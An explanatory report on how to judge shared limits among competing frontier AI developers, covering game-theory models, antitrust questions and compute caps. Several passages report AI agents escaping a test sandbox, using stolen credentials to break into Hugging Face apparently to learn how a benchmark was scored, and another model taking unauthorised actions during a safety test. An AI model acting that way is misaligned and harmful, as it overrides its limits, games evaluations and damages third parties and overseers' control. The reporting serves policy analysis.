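# Shared limits on AI training and deployment among competing developers: how to judge whether they are justified

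## What a shared limit is and how the question arose

A shared limit on AI development is a rule under which competing companies each hold back on condition that the others do too. These companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In 2026 the American ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google with its laboratory Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (Grok). A limit may be a full stop, usually called a pause or a moratorium. Most 2026 proposals are instead for pacing, which means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve while development continues. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A company that paces itself still trains new models, but takes longer to test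 and secure each one.

A shared limit can protect people from a danger that no company will pay to avoid on its own, but it can also let the companies avoid competing. These two effects look similar from outside, so an assessor first needs to know how companies make and use AI models in order to distinguish them.

### What there is to limit

Developers build a language model in two phases, pre-training and fine-tuning, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*. In pre-training, the model processes millions or billions of text documents, repeatedly predicting the next word. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine its output, to make its predictions slightly better. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts these parameters further, using smaller sets of examples and feedback,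 until the model follows instructions and does useful work.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word). Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Fifty thousand chips that each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish that run in about 28 days, so someone who knows how many chips a company ran, and for how long, can estimate how much compute it used.

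Developers can also limit deployment intensity, which is how much a trained model is used, measured in users, running copies or computing power. It includes use inside the company, which has become large but is hidden from the public. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

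Much of that internal work is automated AI research, the use of AI systems to design, train and test their successors. This is the third candidate for a limit. At every release, Anthropic asks its newest model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another trial, agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed roughly 23 per cent in about a week. However, humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The most advanced form of automated AI research would be recursive self-improvement,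 in which an AI system builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic said in June that nobody had achieved this yet.

### Three ways to slow down

A developer can decide to slow down without anyone else's consent, and the decision binds only that developer. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that in November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

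A government can also set the rule. Amodei wants a statute that would impose a similar wait, of 60 to 90 days, on frontier developers generally. Such a law would bind even unwilling companies, whatever their rivals did.

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised one another to wait 60 days, the measure would be the same, but each company would be holding back in exchange for the others doing so. This third way, an agreement among rivals, raises most of the difficulties, because it holds only as long as each party believes the others are keeping to it, and because the parties are firms that are legally expected to compete.

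In mixed forms, a government may broker an agreement, supervise it or merely permit it. In September Amodei asked Washington for permission, in the form of a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

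### Why the law suspects agreements to do less

Competition law treats an agreement among rivals to produce less as a typical offence. If only one bakery in a town bakes less bread, its customers can buy from another, but if all the bakeries agree to bake less, customers have no alternative and pay more for less bread. The same holds when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly. Four people who pay for AI subscriptions have made this argument in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they object to the "shortcut" of companies slowing down together, but not to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety.

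The bakery comparison is incomplete because a developer that moves too fast, unlike a baker who bakes too much, may harm people who never bought its product and have no say in how carefully it works. Competition does little for these people and may make their position worse. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI argues, in a comment that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, that competitive pressure by default favours whoever will move fastest and accept the most risk. Where this is true, an agreement to do less can leave the public better off even though customers get less.

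If four developers who would each release a better model every four months agree to release one every eight months instead, a subscriber paying $20 a month spends $80 on a model that competition would already have replaced. That loss is the same whether the developers are buying time to fix a dangerous fault or just saving on research. The two cases differ in how large the danger is, what the developers do with the extra months, and whether a smaller step would have been enough. The companies' stated motives are weak evidence, since members of a cartel would give the same reasons. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that a refusal would expose their talk as a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to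 suit the companies they regulate. His challenge is a fair test only if a company can in fact slow down alone.

### From the open letter to the second essay

The idea predates the present dispute. Early in 2023 OpenAI wrote that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the compute they use for new models. In March of that year the non-profit Future of Life Institute quoted the passage in an open letter and added that the point had come. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one. It did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, as Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time. No laboratory paused.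 Amodei still thinks the proposal made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so the extra months would have had no good use.

In February 2026, according to Dawn, Anthropic withdrew a pledge to hold back potentially dangerous AI and said it would no longer do so if rivals were close to matching its capabilities. In June it replaced that unconditional pledge with a conditional offer, writing that it expected it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The offer depended on verification systems that did not exist at the time, and saying that it "expected" to slow down was a weaker commitment than saying that it would.

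In Anthropic's account, a meaningful pause requires several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each must be able to check that the others have stopped. The parties must also agree beforehand on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Later proposals draw on these conditions. The main difficulty is checking, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips and data they use have many innocent uses. A company that secretly continued while the others paused could take the lead. Arms-control treaties have overcome comparable obstacles, but Anthropic notes that their inspection regimes took decades to build. A single laboratory could pause immediately, but this would mostly change which developer leads.

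In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a hacking benchmark in an isolated environment. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the models found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the open internet, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's production systems. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models were extremely focused on solving the benchmark and had inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counted about 700 agents in the attack and concluded in August 2026, in *Brief independent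 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test.

The direct damage was small, but Amodei worries that a group of more skilled agents with the same disposition could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months of his writing. This is one executive's forecast. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests, which matters for designing a limit because parties to an agreement cannot report breaches they have not noticed.

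On 28 July employees of the frontier developers published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. A copy of the list saved that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a handful from elsewhere. Willison later counted 1,324.

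Those numbers need careful interpretation, because nearly half the first day's signatures came from one company and SpaceXAI's staff were conspicuously missing. The signers also disagreed about what they wanted. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, would prefer the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. The statement is good evidence that many insiders fear the race, but much weaker evidence that they would accept any particular limit.

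The chief executives followed on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Altman, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly endorsed it, though Hassabis cautioned that "the details need working through". Berkowitz wondered whether the four meant the same thing by "slow".

Six days later, the four subscribers filed their proposed class action in the federal court for the Northern District of California. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) dates the filing to 18 September. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed a White House accord, which Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe as a voluntary pledge of internal controls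 and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on 30 November and outlined legislation. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, treated Anthropic's delay of its own training as the news in the essay.

### The questions an assessor asks

Someone who must judge a proposed limit, or draft one, can take the questions in this order:

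1. Could the developers slow down one by one? If they could, they have no need to agree on anything.
2. What should the limit apply to: training compute, deployment intensity, automated AI research, or the pace of improvement itself?
3. What would a developer gain by defection, that is, by breaking the limit while others keep it, and what would the others lose?
4. Does the limit bind all competitors equally, and how much frontier development falls outside it?
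5. Does the delay buy enough safety to warrant its cost, and would a lighter measure buy as much?
6. Do the terms fix what starts and ends the limit, and can the parties discover a breach in time to respond?
7. Would the agreement survive under United States antitrust law?
8. Would it survive under European and British competition law?
9. What verdict do the answers give on an actual proposal, such as Amodei's plan or a cap on deployment, and how much of that verdict rests on guesswork?

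## Establishing that developers cannot slow down one by one

A shared limit deprives customers of something as soon as it starts, so its defenders must show both that AI development is dangerous and that each developer, deciding alone, goes faster than it would like because it expects the others to do the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes this situation from two similar ones.

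### Three games

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. In the tables below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. These values are in arbitrary units and account for profit, reputation and the risk of a disaster.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If developer B slows down, developer A gets 8 units by racing and 6 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. The same is true of B, so each gets 3 when both could have had 6. Promising to slow down does not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise. A penalty of more than 2 units for racing would make slowing down the better choice for each developer, whatever the other does.

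| Stag hunt | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them could leave to catch a hare alone. Racing while B slows is now worth 5 to A, less than the 6 it gets if both slow. A wants to slow if B will, and races only for fear that B might race. Assurance is enough here, because neither has a reason to race if it can see that the other has slowed.

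| Harmony | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 6, 6 | 4, 5 |
| A races | 5, 4 | 3, 3 |

In a harmony game, each company does better by slowing down, whatever the other does. Neither needs a promise from the other, and an agreement would add no safety beyond what their separate decisions already provide.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the general condition. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B slows. Slowing is rational for A if

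*p* × (both slow) + (1 − *p*) × (A slows alone) > *p* × (A races alone) + (1 − *p*) × (both race).

With the stag hunt numbers, the condition becomes 6*p* + (1 − *p*) > 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so A slows down if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will too. No value of *p* satisfies the condition in the prisoner's dilemma, while every value does in the harmony game. These results assume that each game is played only once. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a breach later, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt.

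A developer's past behavior is the best guide to which game it is in. If it held back while its rivals raced, it was in a harmony game, at least for a delay of that length. If it held back only after it saw rivals do so, and then kept holding back, it was probably in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would use a rival's pause to pull ahead. An assessor with access to internal plans can also ask what the company expected to lose from a three-month delay if rivals delayed too, and if they did not.

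Public statements are weaker evidence. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" said "intense competitive pressure" kept any one laboratory from slowing down. They know the business, but the same belief excuses their employers for racing. Anthropic's conditional offer in June is closer to what a company in a stag hunt would write, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same offer and later break it. Since September, executives have also had a reason to word such statements with a court in mind, because the subscribers suing the four developers built their complaint from the companies' public remarks, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

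The answer can differ between companies. If company A is in a stag hunt but company B would gain by racing alone, A will race too once it understands B's position. The answer can also depend on the length of the delay, because a company that can easily delay for two weeks may be unable to delay for three months.

### Hockey helmets and antlers

The economist Thomas Schelling generalised the two-player dilemma to large groups in a 1973 article, *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. His first example was professional ice hockey. Most players then played without helmets, even after a blow from a stick fractured the skull of Ted Green of the Boston Bruins in 1969. Many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage or expose them to ridicule. One player told a reporter that it was foolish not to wear one, but he didn't because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind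 if the league made them all do it. The National Hockey League required helmets for new players from 1979.

Some developers can benefit from slowing down together even if others don't join them. Schelling defined *k* as the size of the smallest group whose members do better by all holding back than they would if nobody did, even though everyone outside the group carries on. If there are five developers and *k* is three, three of them can benefit from slowing down while the other two continue at full speed. Each of the three would still do better by leaving, so the group needs a way to keep its members from doing so. If *k* is five, slowing down together benefits the developers only if all five take part.

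In *The Darwin Economy* (2011), the economist Robert Frank explains why such races are so common, using bull elk as an example. Large antlers help a bull defeat other males but slow him down in the woods when wolves chase him. In a fight, the size of his antlers matters only relative to his rival's. If every bull's antlers shrank by half, the same bulls would win the same fights and more of them would escape the wolves. Frank calls this a positional arms race, where the prize depends on rank, so everyone's effort cancels out. A rule that cuts everyone's effort equally preserves the ranking and spares everyone the wasted effort.

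Competition between frontier developers is partly positional. A customer who wants the best model cares which company is ahead, and the order would stay the same if every company took two months longer over each release. But a better model may help a doctor or a programmer whichever company built it, while the larger antlers in Frank's example help only the bull that has them. Frank's argument therefore supports a limit only to the extent that the race wastes effort or causes harm, and an assessor has to subtract users' losses from the limit's benefits.

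For the same reason, proof of a prisoner's dilemma does not by itself justify an agreement. Two shops in a price war face such a dilemma, since each would prefer that both kept prices high but cuts its own anyway. Askell and colleagues use price wars as their example of a collective action problem that mostly benefits consumers, and they note that competition law exists to stop companies from solving such problems. The case for restraint is different where the race harms people outside the market, as pollution does. Someone defending a shared limit must therefore prove both that the developers face a prisoner's dilemma and that it harms the public.

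### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model how far a race can erode safety. They suppose that *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

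A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But its own AI also becomes more likely to fail, which matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and loss are equal, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*, so it grows with more teams or more hostile ones.

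With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.25 per team. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time and would expect 0.5, twice as much, which illustrates Frank's point. But each would be tempted to break an agreement on complete safety. A team that secretly cut its safety to about 0.82 would raise its expected payoff to 0.54 and reduce its partner's to 0.33.

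Knowledge of capabilities changes the result. When every team knows everyone's, the leader only has to stay out of the runner-up's reach. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can overtake it only by taking Δ less care. That stops being worthwhile when the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses this level, up to a maximum of 1. A narrow lead produces a reckless leader: at *e* = 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With μ = 2, the formulas give these risks:

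| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Ignorance is always safest in the model. The comparison between the last two columns can reverse when μ and *e* are both low. Adding a team can also reduce risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

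The finding about information complicates the design of a shared limit, because developers must be able to check on one another, and checks reveal who is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should sometimes keep their capabilities secret, but they concede that secrecy makes trust and agreement harder. One answer is for inspectors to report whether a developer has complied without disclosing how capable its models are.

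These results assume that the race has a finish line, that the winner takes everything, that skimping on safety always makes a team faster, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. They also assume that each team chooses its level of safety once, with no law or customer to punish a careless choice. The percentages are therefore useless as forecasts of the risk in 2026, although the direction of the effects is informative. Askell and colleagues think AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which a company that falls behind can recover, and this would weaken the pressure to cut corners. They add that companies entering a market late often do better than pioneers, whose research they can copy. Where that is true, a developer loses little by slowing down alone, and the dilemma may vanish. The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, however, understates the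 danger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any developer had won the race, and a developer in fifth place could have a similar accident.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, ask what would make restraint rational for companies in this position. They find five factors, each corresponding to one term in their condition.

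| Factor | Meaning | Term |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer thinks the others will probably hold back | *p* |
| Shared upside | All gain a lot if all hold back | Both slow |
| Low exposure | A developer that holds back alone loses little | A slows alone |
| Low advantage | A developer that races alone gains little | A races alone |
| Shared downside | All lose a lot if all race | Both race |

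They use "cooperation" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety. Companies that do this can still compete over everything else. A shared limit on pace requires more of them, because it restricts the competition itself.

The factors affect one another. If two developers are nearly level, either can take the lead by breaking the limit. Each therefore has more to gain from breaking it and less reason to trust the other, which has the same incentive. The paper also lists what its two-by-two table leaves out. Real companies cooperate to varying degrees, may break a rule without meaning to, and may disagree about whether someone has broken it. All three are likely with a limit on something as hard to define as automated AI research.

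Much of the public dispute is about the last factor. Amodei believes that unrestrained racing could end in hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which makes the "both race" cell very bad for everyone. Sacks thinks people exaggerate the danger. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If he is right and mutual racing is worth 7 to each company instead of 3, both do better by racing than by slowing together, which is worth 6, and there is no collective action problem to solve. An assessor therefore needs a view on how dangerous the technology is to determine which game the developers are playing.

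### Whether developers could simply slow down

Sacks also has an argument that does not depend on his view of the danger. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies that they are the frontier and can decline to build superintelligence whenever they like. He also told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline developers, and that an approval process should not replace them.

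Liability works in other industries. Drug companies also profit from being early, but Askell and colleagues argue that regulation, lawsuits and customers keep them from racing to the bottom on safety by penalizing their failures. Europe is moving in this direction. Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026 it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not need to prove negligence.

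Liability can deter ordinary accidents much better than the disasters that Amodei fears, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can expect to pay at most $10 billion. Liability therefore gives it at most a tenth of the incentive it should have. Buyers cannot make up the difference, because they can seldom judge how safe a model is and many of the likely victims are not customers.

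Amodei gives some support to the view that companies can act alone. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a careful practice is feasible and others copy it. In his November essay, he says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that a company sets a stronger example when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field.

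The mechanism is plausible for practices that attract staff or customers and take little time. One example is the use of embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access inside a developer. Anthropic committed to them without waiting for anyone else, and the White House accord later recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Amodei writes that limiting the rate of progress, however, requires coordination. So under his plan, adopting evaluators is a harmony game, while pacing is one of the other two games.

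Two pauses in 2026 allow a partial test of whether a developer can slow down alone. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, after continuing to treat its environment as a simulation despite evidence that it was on the live internet.

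Both companies introduced new controls. OpenAI's monitoring tools now alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a scanner that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment.

Sacks can fairly cite these pauses as evidence, since two close rivals stopped some of their most valuable work without a contract, a waiver or a law. But each was fixing a fault that had just embarrassed it and could have exposed it to lawsuits, so it had good reasons to stop regardless of what its rival did. Nolan observes that both seemed anxious not to lose customers by slowing down too much. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that serious preventative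 controls still seemed to be missing. Pausing after an accident also does little good if the first serious accident is the one that needed to be prevented.

Anthropic's measures in November are more informative because they followed no single breach. Its 14-day wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait that Amodei wants the law to require of every developer. The gap is a rough measure of how much extra delay the company thinks it can't accept unless its rivals delay too, although a critic could reply that Anthropic has simply not tried a longer wait. Its six-week delay to pre-training was more substantial, at about a third of the cycle for a developer that releases a model every four months.

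Earlier promises to pause are evidence against relying on each developer to decide separately. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, promising to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published comparable frameworks by February 2025, much as the Race to the Top would predict. By 2026, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, all four companies had weakened or dropped their commitments to pause at specified levels of danger. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

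The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk and chose reviewers who largely share its concerns, which is a reason for some caution about its grades. The companies might also say that experience showed their early thresholds were badly drawn. But Anthropic tied its retreat in February to whether rivals were close to matching its capabilities, and OpenAI had reserved a similar freedom when it revised its framework in April 2025. A company in a harmony game would not need such a clause. Companies followed each other in making the promise while it required little of them, then loosened it as their models approached the point where keeping it would mean giving something up.

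On this evidence, developers can bring in outside evaluators, make repairs after an incident and accept delays of a few weeks on their own, so an agreement among rivals on those measures would fail this first test. There is a reasonable case that they cannot accept delays of several months on their own. It is less clear whether they face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because no developer has yet had to decide what to do while its rivals visibly held back for that long.

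### What a developer owes when its rivals race

A developer that cannot safely slow down alone may conclude that it has no duty to try. The philosopher Joseph Heath offers a way to test that conclusion in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). On his market failures approach, societies let companies pursue profit because competition, under the right conditions, directs resources to where people value them most. Those conditions include informed buyers, no company with the power to set prices, and no uncompensated harm to outsiders. The law cannot enforce them all, so Heath argues that managers should refuse profits that depend on violating them, even when those profits are legal.

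On Heath's approach, it is wrong for a developer to gain speed by exposing outsiders to danger, because it profits from a risk that others bear. It is also wrong for rivals to restrict output to raise prices. A shared limit can prevent the first wrong but can also be a way of doing the second, so on Heath's principles developers may restrain themselves only as far as the danger to outsiders requires.

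Etye Steinberg objected in a 2017 reply, *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, that real markets always violate some of the ideal conditions. Economists have known since the 1950s that meeting one more condition in such a market can make the overall result worse if others remain unmet. This theory of the second best undermines the claim that each company promotes efficiency by behaving as if the market were ideal.

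The objection applies closely to AI. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2 per cent if careful developer A leads and 5 per cent if careless developer B does. If each is equally likely to lead, the overall risk is 3.5 per cent. If A slows down and B's chance of leading rises to 80 per cent, the overall risk rises to 4.4 per cent, even though A has behaved better.

A developer may argue that it cannot slow down because a more reckless rival would take the lead. This argument is easy to abuse, since the rival may be just as sure that it is the careful one, and if both act on that belief, they race. A developer that relies on the argument should let outsiders check whether it really is safer than its rivals. The argument also applies only to restraint that would give up the lead. A company can report its accidents promptly, admit evaluators and support rules that would bind every developer, including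 itself, without letting a more reckless rival overtake it.

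## Choosing what to limit

A promise to slow down becomes a rule only when the parties agree on a quantity to measure. Ideally they would measure danger, or at least capability, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives this as its main argument for counting computing operations instead. A developer can estimate their number before training begins, and outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips. MIRI wants a long international halt in progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every kind of thinking. Competing developers who only want to slow down can choose from more quantities, some of which track the danger more closely but are harder to measure.

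### Compute per training run

The operations in a training run equal the number of chips, times the operations each can perform in a second, times utilisation (the share of that speed the chips reach in practice), times the seconds they run. For 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, used at 40 per cent for 90 days, the result is

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

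The largest training runs have probably now passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. An H100 performs up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so at 40 per cent utilisation the site could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 47 hours, and 46 such runs in 90 days. A cap on each run therefore limits how far a developer can advance in a single run, but the developer can still do many smaller runs, experiment and serve customers.

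The final training run also accounts for only part of the compute used to develop a model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor but probably used more in total, once experiments are included. The company's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Counting compute per run would therefore have shown a decrease while the total was probably rising.

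Developers could also get under a cap by distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a student that stays below a legal threshold while nearly matching a teacher above it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre addresses this by adding the teacher's training compute to the student's. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) closes two other loopholes. It sets a separate, lower cap on further training of existing models. It also stops developers from lowering their compute totals by using less precise arithmetic, which chips perform faster. Developers must count either the operations they performed or the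 equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

### How better methods erode a fixed cap

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If this efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a cap that is meant to hold capability still must shrink by the same factor:

cap after *t* years = starting cap ÷ *g*ᵗ

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a training cap of 10²⁶ FLOP must fall to 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two to keep limiting models to the same level of capability. If the parties leave the cap at 10²⁶, a developer that obeys it can after two years train a model that would have taken nine times as much compute when the cap was set.

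Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold, from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023. Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds about sixfold overall and ninefold among the models with the best methods, with a range from 3 to 40. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds rates of 16 to 60 for the models of 2023 to 2025 and forecasts 20 for the following year. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is at the low end. It pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5, giving most weight to the compute needed to run models rather than to train them.

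| Yearly gain in efficiency | Estimate from | A 10²⁶ cap must fall in one year to | A fixed cap allows ten times as much after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Tadepalli | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 30 months |
| 3× | Scher and colleagues | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 15 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 12 months |
| 20× | MIRI | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 9 months |

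These studies do not all measure the same thing. MIRI's figure is how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. That rate matters most for how soon a small company or a criminal group could catch up with the leaders.

Uncertainty about efficiency growth matters even more for pacing than for a halt. Suppose capability follows the logarithm of training compute multiplied by efficiency, and the parties want to halve its speed. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the product grows 15-fold. Because the scale is logarithmic, halving the speed means limiting the product's growth to √15, or about 3.9-fold, a year. With efficiency growing threefold, the cap on compute can then rise by 29 per cent a year. If efficiency is growing tenfold instead, the product grows 50-fold, half speed is about 7.1-fold, and the cap must fall by 29 per cent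 a year. Negotiators who disagree about efficiency growth could therefore disagree about whether the cap should rise or fall.

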